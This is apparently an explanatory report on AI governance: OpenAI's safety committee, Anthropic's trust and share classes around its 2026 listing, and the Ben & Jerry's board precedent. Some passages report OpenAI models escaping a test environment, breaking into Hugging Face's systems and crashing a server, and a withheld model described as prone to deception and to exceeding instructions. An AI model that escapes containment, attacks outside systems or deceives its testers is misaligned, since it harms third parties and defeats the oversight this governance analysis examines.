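This is good evidence that the committee has changed OpenAI's schedule, which the directors of 2023 never tried to do, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand commercial pressure. Kolter's account does not identify the models or give the length of the delays. The company may have complied because it accepts the committee's authority, or because waiting a few days did it little harm. A long delay while a rival was about to launch would be a harder test.

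A different weakness became apparent on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff had noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board as early as May. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company suspended the evaluations after agents crashed an internal server on July 4, then resumed them on July 7. It later paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

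The committee's best-known power, to delay releases, would not have helped, because OpenAI was testing these models and had not released them. The committee's authority also covers "model development and deployment", so it could have asked the company to stop the evaluations if it had known about them. But the briefings OpenAI promised in 2024 were for major releases, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

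It is also unclear what part the committee played in OpenAI's most prominent decision to withhold a model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The decision reflects the current executives' judgment if they made it unprompted, but if the committee ordered it, it would be the strongest example so far of a board-level body stopping a commercial launch.

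### Two reviews by outside critics

Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan. OpenAI subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, as part of its defense against Musk. Although the campaign is not neutral, it has compared the agreements with OpenAI's public conduct term by term.

Its November 2025 review called the final structure "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The group considered the committee's approval right the most important gain. It was less impressed by the Foundation's power to dismiss directors, because nearly the same people sat on both boards. It proposed judging the new structure over the following year by whether OpenAI's directors took their separate duties seriously, appointed an independent director and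 a qualified chief executive for the Foundation, gave the committee full-time staff, and published more about how the arrangement worked.

Most of this had not happened by the group's second review, in early September 2026. The Foundation had no chief executive. It had hired people to make grants, but the group found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince had become directors in July, but each sat on both boards and ran a company that was an OpenAI customer. The written resolution defining the committee's authority was still secret. The group rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony, but "potentially noncompliant" on three other terms, including the rule that directors consider only the mission.

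The evidence for a breach of that rule is weak. The review relies mainly on the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, which show that OpenAI made poor safety decisions. But directors can make a poor decision, or fail to hear about one, without thinking about shareholders' money. Proving a breach would require meeting minutes or testimony about the directors' reasons.

The complaint about staff is more serious. The committee's members work part-time and oversee a company with thousands of employees. Without analysts of their own, they must rely on the company to tell them which test results are worrying. But the memorandum obliges the company to supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee still has no staff, it is probably because the Foundation's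 directors have not insisted on any.

Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The first statement is true in that the company employs the safety researchers, but the attorneys general put the safety committee under the Foundation so that someone other than the company would check the researchers' work. TechCrunch asked OpenAI for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the summer's incidents and received no answer, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.

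Soon after the second review, the OpenAI Foundation dealt with one of the review's criticisms. It announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI.

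The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the Foundation. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that deadline. The requirement is for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Not For Private Gain had expected that a new appointee would qualify.

Christiano is unlikely to treat the job as a formality. He subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He listed slowing development among the measures companies can take without waiting for their rivals. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior they can verify, which is difficult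 while the committee's decisions remain confidential.

### Directors with two roles

If its other members have not changed, the committee now has five, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Critics argue that people who share responsibility for the business cannot be relied on to stop it. A director who has approved a sales forecast may find it hard to vote for a delay that would cause the company to miss it. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.

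Legally, these directors face no conflict on safety, because under the company's charter and the Foundation's purpose they must consider only the mission, whichever board they are sitting on. The agreements also require annual training on the subject. The overlap has advantages too. Directors who attend the company's meetings know what it plans to launch, and a committee that includes three of them is unlikely to find the company's board united against it. Both would have helped the directors of 2023, who had little information and few allies.

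The rule against considering shareholders' profits is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the Foundation's own wealth depends on OpenAI's growth. Not For Private Gain estimated the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in 2026, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worries that this could bias the committee toward speed. The directors receive none of the money personally, but it pays for medical research and other charitable work that they may sincerely regard as part of the mission. The rule does not clearly prevent them from considering how much good the Foundation's shares could do.

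The overlap between the two boards probably weakens the Foundation's power over the company's directors more than the committee's power over releases. Kolter and Christiano need one more vote to delay a model, and the member who gives it would lose only time. The committee had made its two formal requests by May 2026, when Kolter was its only member from outside the company's board. Members of the Foundation's board would have to vote out their colleagues or themselves to remove the company's directors, so they are unlikely to use that power, even as a last resort, if the company defies the committee.

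A stock listing would put these arrangements under more pressure. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed its listing. Nothing in the California memorandum ends the Foundation's rights when the company goes public. They last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, which only its own board can give up. The Foundation would also have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a charter amendment that took away its sole right to appoint directors. But new investors would dilute its ordinary stake, which may already have fallen to about 22%, making it harder for the Foundation to block a shareholder vote to remove a cautious director.

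## Anthropic's trust and founder share, before and after its 2026 stock listing

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The new shareholders have almost no control over the company. A trust created in 2023 elects most of its directors, and the seven co-founders hold a majority of the general vote, which they acquired as part of the listing.

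### The trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic's leaders thought public benefit corporation status was not enough, because only shareholders could elect, remove or sue the company's directors. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that these powers push directors to favor shareholders, and that this is a particular problem in AI, where a mistake could harm people who own no shares and have never dealt with the company.

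The trust has five seats for trustees, who own no part of Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The company created a class of stock for the trust, called Class T, which carries no right to profits. The trust uses it mainly to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic's trust is legally a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. It has the same purpose as Anthropic, so the trustees must make sure the company balances shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission.

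Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to approve products or set commercial strategy. For instance, by choosing the directors, they would make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and not simply race to be first to market. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised Anthropic on the arrangement as outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance".

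The trust must also receive advance notice of certain major actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found two examples in the company's charter, handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. A right to notice is weaker than a power to block, because trustees who object to a transfer have to persuade the directors they elected to stop it.

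### How slowly the trust used its power

Anthropic increased the trust's power in steps that depended on the date and on how much money the company had raised. The trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic said the delay let it correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and that it believed young companies often work best when few people have to agree.

The trustees took most of the available time to fill their board seats. Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined the board in 2024, followed by Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, in early 2026. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats, their first majority.

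The majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on May 22, and loops found his seat still empty on October 7, less than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. His departure left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months Dario Amodei had the deciding vote if the two halves of the board disagreed.

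Shareholders did not cause the trustees to lose their majority, which the trustees could have restored at any time by filling the vacant seat. They may have been looking for a director willing to join just before a stock listing, and that search can reasonably take months. But the seat was vacant while Anthropic settled the terms of its listing, when a majority would have been especially useful to them.

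### The clause for removing the trust

The 2023 design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power, on the theory that Anthropic would by then know more about how the structure worked and have more to lose from undoing it. The company expected smaller changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders.

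A clause like this guards against trustees who become incompetent or act for their own purposes, but it also lets shareholders remove trustees for doing their job well. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this objection early on, noting that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The criticism was hard to answer while the company kept the trust agreement private, because outsiders could not tell how many votes were needed or which shareholders held them.

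loops examined the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. The removal mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed that agreement and a separate agreement among the founders as exhibits to its prospectus on October 26, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

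Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In 2023, a supermajority of shareholders, many of them outside investors, had that power. It therefore survived the listing, but appears to have moved to the founders and employees. Investors who buy shares on Nasdaq apparently can't remove the trust without the support of the founders, who in turn need the employees' support.

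### Five classes of shares

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that, before the listing, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a special share that would give the founders collective control of most votes. The company's leaders had never had extra votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The prospectus lists five classes of stock, including the founders' special share.

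| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, at one vote a share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
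| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' 50.1% stays the same no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues, whereas in most companies, founders who keep selling stock to pay for growth eventually lose their majority. Anthropic's founders can also keep their say in the Class F vote after giving away 98% of their own shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This matters because each has pledged to give away 80%.

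Outside investors lost their reserved board seat with the listing. Anthropic created the seat in 2023, along with the trust, to make sure the board would hear investors' views, and Razavi held it before the listing. Under the prospectus, a general vote that the founders control decides every board seat outside the trust's majority.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls this structure "novel" and lists a group of risk factors about it. Buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on, "regardless of how they vote". Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one shareholder, the trust, elects most of its board. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according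 to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

### If every public shareholder wants faster releases

Suppose that in 2027 a rival launches a better model, Anthropic's share price falls by a third, and every public shareholder wants Anthropic to shorten its safety testing. At the annual meeting, they propose a resolution calling for shorter testing and nominate their own candidates for the board.

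Out of every 1,000 general votes, the Class A shares together have 499 and the founders' Class F share has 501. If the founders oppose the resolution, it fails even though no member of the public voted against it. The founders' Class A shares would widen the margin. The candidates also lose, because the trust fills four of the seven seats without a public vote and the founders' 501 votes decide the other three.

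The founders vote their Class F share as a block, and a majority of them decides how. If four founders oppose the resolution and three support it, all 501 votes count against it. If one of the four abstains instead, the founders are split three to three. Without a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Almost all the Class A votes are for the resolution, so almost all 501 Class F votes are too, and it passes easily.

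The outcome can therefore depend on a single founder. A deadlock would also become more likely if one founder left, because the remaining six could split evenly without anyone abstaining. Dario Amodei would have more influence than the other founders in a deadlock. Rijo found that two charities that own Anthropic shares have irrevocably given him their votes, which would presumably help decide how the Class F share divides.

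Even if the resolution passed, it would probably not bind the board, because Delaware law puts the board in charge of managing the company. Shareholders' most effective response might be to sell their shares, because the founders could not use their votes to stop the share price from falling.

### If the founders disagree with the trust

Suppose the founders want to release a model in March, but the trustees believe it needs three more months of testing. Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it appointed a new trustee in July 2026. But according to Popular AI, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy under the prospectus. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees can't order a delay. They can advise against the launch, and they reportedly contributed to Anthropic's decision to limit the release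 of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They can also comment publicly, as the trust did at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

If the founders reject the advice, the trustees have to rely on their four directors, who owe their duties to Anthropic and don't have to do what the trustees want. If all four agree that the model needs more testing, they can outvote the other three, instruct management to wait, and dismiss Dario Amodei if he refuses. The founders could not use their 50.1% to prevent this, because it doesn't elect or remove the trust's directors. If some of the four sided with the founders, the trustees could replace them but might struggle to find replacements before March.

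If one of the four seats were empty, as one was in early October, the board would instead split three to three over the same dispute. Under the charter at that time, Dario Amodei could then break the tie in favor of the March launch. The conflict of interest would prevent him from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but his opponents would still lack the majority they needed to dismiss him.

If a full board voted to wait, the founders could ask the employees for support. By Mowshowitz's reading, the two groups together could overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave in 2023 to get their way, but Anthropic's could help overrule the trust without leaving. The trust's directors would know this when they voted, and might give way if they expected the staff to support the founders.

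The staff might not support trustees who wanted a delay. A delay could make employees' shares less valuable, and employees may trust founders they know more than trustees they have never met. But some employees worry about catastrophic risk themselves, and trustees who explained their reasons well might persuade much of the staff.

Employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor. This rule is unlikely to discourage anyone from resigning, because the shares have no monetary value. It mainly prevents competitors' employees from voting on who controls Anthropic.

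### When the founders leave

The Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, if only three founders remained and they agreed, they would have the same 50.1% of the vote that all seven have today. After the share lapses, Class A shareholders will decide general votes, and the resolution for faster releases would pass.

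They still won't control the board, because the Class T share has no expiry date and the trust will go on electing most of the directors. The board will also divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. American companies once commonly used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. A buyer who acquired every Class A share would need up to three years to replace the directors whom shareholders elect, and the trust's directors would still hold a majority.

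Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point on. Its position will be stronger than it is now, because the founders will no longer be there to overrule it with the staff's help. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who isn't committed to its mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these leave them wide discretion and would be a poor substitute for trustees who cared about safety.

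### How much the structure protects

The main argument for the structure is that it lets Anthropic accept losses that ordinary shareholders would not. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and investors cannot vote them out for postponing a launch.

Investors did not seem to demand much in return for accepting weak voting rights. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offering price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares might have sold for even more with ordinary voting rights, but weak ones did not prevent the sale. Such arrangements have also become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that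 went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founders with extra votes run companies better, because the founders of the most promising companies are also in the best position to insist on extra votes.

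But voting rights don't protect Anthropic from financial pressure. Amazon and Google hold mostly nonvoting shares, but they can apply pressure through their funding. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, Rijo reports, and Amazon's funding also has conditions. Broadcom, which supplies chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent, at 9% interest. If Anthropic delayed a major model for six months and missed a revenue target, it might lose money it was counting on without a shareholder vote. Microsoft similarly had influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a vote on its board.

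### Seven founders with shares of their own

The seven founders can use their voting power for or against restraint. If every public shareholder voted for longer safety testing and the founders opposed it, that resolution would also fail by 501 votes to 499. The Class F share therefore restrains Anthropic only when most of the founders want it to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, need only two of the other five founders to make a majority.

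The founders have a large financial stake in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Together they own about a tenth of the company but hold just over half of the general votes. A delay that reduced the share price by 10% would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. If they gave away 80% of their shares, each would lose about $400 million instead, although founders who care about the causes they support may not want those gifts to lose value either.

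Such wealth can also make restraint easier. Someone with $4 billion left after giving away the rest doesn't need the next launch to succeed, while an employee hoping to buy a house might need it to. The founders left OpenAI together and built a company around concern about the dangers of AI, so they have more reason than most executives to take a warning seriously. But these are reasons to trust particular people, and no rule requires those people to stay cautious.

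The trustees, who have no shares and can elect a majority of the board, are supposed to provide the independent judgment that the founders can't. The possibility of an override weakens this check precisely when the founders feel strongly, although having to persuade thousands of employees is a real obstacle. The trustees also choose their own successors, and investors cannot easily remove them. The law professor Jesse Fried objects to mission guardians in general for these reasons, Fortune (2026) reported.

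### What the trustees know

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports this. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, and Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works on national security. By the listing, the trust had four members, none of whom had made a career in AI safety research. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one left of the original five. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment five days before Anthropic filed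 its prospectus.

The directors they have chosen have similar backgrounds. Hastings ran an entertainment company. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until testing is finished. But he and Liddell would need help from Anthropic's own researchers to judge whether a model had deceived its testers.

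Since the trustees' main job is to choose directors, experience of running institutions is a sensible qualification. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions under pressure, and Fontaine and Stubbs understand how governments might use or steal a powerful model. The trustees' lack of technical expertise would matter more in the dispute over the March launch. The founders include prominent AI researchers, who could tell the trustees that a worrying result was an artifact of the test. A trustee with Christiano's training could check that claim and, if it was wrong, explain why to the others. Without one, they would have to find an outside expert quickly or take the founders' word. The trustees could appoint an AI safety researcher to the seat that was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

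## Ben & Jerry's: what an older board with power over investors suggests

In 2000, the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and agreed to let a board it did not control guard the company's social mission. In 2026, Fried and Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, compared that arrangement with governance at OpenAI and Anthropic. They concluded that a board whose directors investors cannot remove may harm investors as well as the mission it is meant to protect. Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss, and he and Reiter show little sympathy for Ben & Jerry's directors.

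### What the directors could do

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for profit and for causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. To buy the company, Unilever accepted an eleven-seat board on which it filled only two seats. The other nine directors elected one another and their successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

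Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's finances and operations and directed its staff. The board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It decided which charities received the company's money, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the Ben & Jerry's name in a way that most directors reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. But unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, it could not dismiss the chief executive.

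For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open.

### The dispute of 2021

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. It would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, when it expired at the end of 2022. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, made this decision over Unilever's objections. Israeli law barred Zinger from refusing to sell in particular places, so the company could hardly leave the West Bank without leaving Israel too. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that sentence.

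At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. Zinger sued, as did some Unilever shareholders. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

The boycott probably caused only part of that fall. Unilever published disappointing results around the same time, and one article that Fried and Reiter cite for the initial drop attributes it to rising commodity prices. The pension funds sold almost $1 billion of securities, equal to less than 1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. The political criticism and the lawsuits certainly hurt Unilever, but nobody has separated their effect on the share price from that of its other problems.

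The directors also failed to stop the sales. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. He had depended on a license that the directors could refuse to renew. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

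The directors did gain something by suing over the transfer. Unilever settled by promising $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The directors later accused the company of missing some payments. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. If so, the boycott was less of a failure than "double trouble" suggests.

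### How the owner replaced the directors

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in late 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and applied the limit retroactively, which forced out Mittal and two others. It also told directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation joined the directors' lawsuit after losing its funding, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

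On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The court explained that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include that right (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules.

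Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and said it would replace the foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

These events weaken a premise of Fried and Reiter's paper, which describes the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated" from investors. Magnum got rid of all of them, though no clause allowed it to. Fried and Reiter mention the new bylaws but reply that their legality is disputed and that everyone had treated the directors as unremovable for more than four years. If the courts uphold the bylaws, the directors were secure only as long as the owner chose not to challenge their position.

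The ruling also shows how much depends on who can go to court. OpenAI's Foundation can sue under its contract with the company, and two attorneys general can act if the Foundation does not. The lawyers who advised on Anthropic's trust say the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can shareholder groups that are large and long-standing enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable.

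### Why Fried and Reiter favor a removal clause

Fried and Reiter see a conflict of interest when a company raises money from people who want profit, then lets "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. A company can pay a manager a bonus for raising profits, but nobody knows how to write one for benefiting humanity. If investors also cannot dismiss the guardians, little prevents the guardians from acting on poor judgment. When guardians and investors clash, each side can damage the other, and the mission may suffer too. Fried and Reiter therefore consider such companies risky investments and expect few other companies to adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove.

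They find that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have both had a public crisis, but Anthropic has not. The chocolate maker Hershey is controlled by a charitable trust and the drug company Novo Nordisk by a foundation, but both guardians depend on the company's profits to pay for their own work. The clothing company Patagonia has a mission but no outside investors.

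Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely than OpenAI to have such a crisis. In their view, OpenAI's guardians have more power over investors and must ignore profit on safety questions, whereas Anthropic's trustees may consider it. Before the stock listing, some Anthropic decisions could also require the consent of five of the seven directors or of a director chosen by investors, so the trust's four directors could not always act alone. Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's removal clause, which they call a "kill switch", the most important factor.

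They doubt that OpenAI's directors will cause another crisis soon, because slowing OpenAI would do the public less good now that rivals have caught up, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They expect the risk to grow over decades, because new directors will face disputes that nobody can foresee. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes it difficult to go public, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their agreement.

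Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to expect most companies to install guardians voluntarily, at least without a removal clause. They add that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little, because competitors would take up the profitable projects those companies abandoned. Regulators that have insisted on guardians, as at OpenAI, should worry that the guardians may overreach as well as that they may be too timid. Fried and Reiter do not claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society overall.

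In November 2026, investors in Anthropic's listing paid more than the planned price for shares that apparently don't let them remove guardians on their own. This is evidence that investors won't necessarily insist on that power. They may have trusted the founders, who own a lot of stock, to protect its value. But Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt guardians at the companies they started after leaving OpenAI, which fits Fried and Reiter's prediction that few founders will choose them.

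### The fear that guardians do too little

Other scholars worry more that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter cite as examples Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of public-interest directors at companies like OpenAI "largely symbolic". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, explains how such pressure could work.

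The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of publicly traded companies to take up harmful but profitable activities. In their model, a company avoids such an activity, and a bidder offers to buy the company and start it. Each small shareholder may dislike the harm but sells anyway, knowing that a few shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore start the activity themselves, so that no bidder can offer shareholders more.

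OpenAI and Anthropic gave their shareholders too little power for pressure from them to be the main danger. The chapter argues that the pressure comes from its "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers with stakes in future profits. Employees on a fixed salary usually have some reason to be cautious, because a failed gamble can cost them their jobs while a successful one mostly enriches shareholders. Employees with shares gain much more if the gamble succeeds. AI researchers also have little fear of unemployment.

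One remedy is to link employees' shares to safety. Halden, the fictional developer, might promise a researcher 1,000 shares after three years, but only 500 if one of its models causes a serious accident. Somebody would have to decide what counts as serious. Research on executives whose pay depends on environmental and social targets found that companies set targets the executives nearly always meet. The chapter suggests having an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's trust, make the decision. Three years may also be too short for a danger to appear, but recruits would be reluctant to wait much longer for their shares.

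A company could also borrow money on unusual terms and pay employees and suppliers in cash. Lenders could agree to forgive a bond if the company met its social goals, or accept low interest on a loan that would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission. Either way, existing shareholders would lose money if the company gave up its goals. According to the chapter, too few lenders are likely to accept such terms, partly because private companies cannot sell bonds to the general public. A listed company such as Anthropic has more potential lenders, but it would need very many to cover its computing bills. The chapter concludes that people who believe AI poses serious dangers should not leave the problem to companies.

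### How far the comparison carries over

Ben & Jerry's owner took almost a year to get around the directors' decision and more than four years to remove them. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft reversed the OpenAI board's decision in five days, although neither could vote out any directors. A removal clause would have added little to their power. Fried and Reiter's case is therefore more useful for understanding pressure from investors than pressure from employees, which the Harvard Law Review chapter explains better.

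The boycott was also further from the directors' main job than delaying a model would be from an AI safety board's. The social priorities in the 2000 agreement were matters such as sustainability and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, and the company's articles described its mission as "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. OpenAI's safety committee exists to decide whether a model is ready. Its two formal requests for a delay suggest that guardians can refuse particular launches without provoking a conflict like the one after the boycott.

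The way the boycott failed does carry over to AI companies. The directors could refuse to renew a license, but they could not stop Unilever from giving Zinger a better deal. A safety committee could have the same problem if it halted a model and the researchers took their work to a company with no committee. Microsoft offered OpenAI's employees that chance in 2023.

### Whether a removal clause empties the mission

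Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity is really at risk, if only because they fear public criticism or government intervention. In their view, the clause mainly discourages unreasonable demands. But people often disagree about whether a danger is real. Trustees might find a test result alarming while investors blame a flaw in the test. If the trustees gave way in every such dispute, they would no longer be protecting the mission, even if no one ever used the clause.

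Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that means its trustees are reasonable or have stopped objecting. Fried and Reiter list several possible explanations, including the company's youth and the particular people in charge, and say they do not know which is right.

A clause that lets shareholders remove guardians can still protect them considerably if it requires enough votes. In early 2026 Anthropic's seven founders together owned about 13% of the company. If removal had required 90% of the shares, the founders could have blocked it by themselves. The actual threshold was still secret at the time.

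Who can use the clause also matters. At Anthropic, the founders and employees together now appear to have that power, and the Harvard Law Review chapter's reasoning implies that employees with shares are among the people most likely to push for profit.

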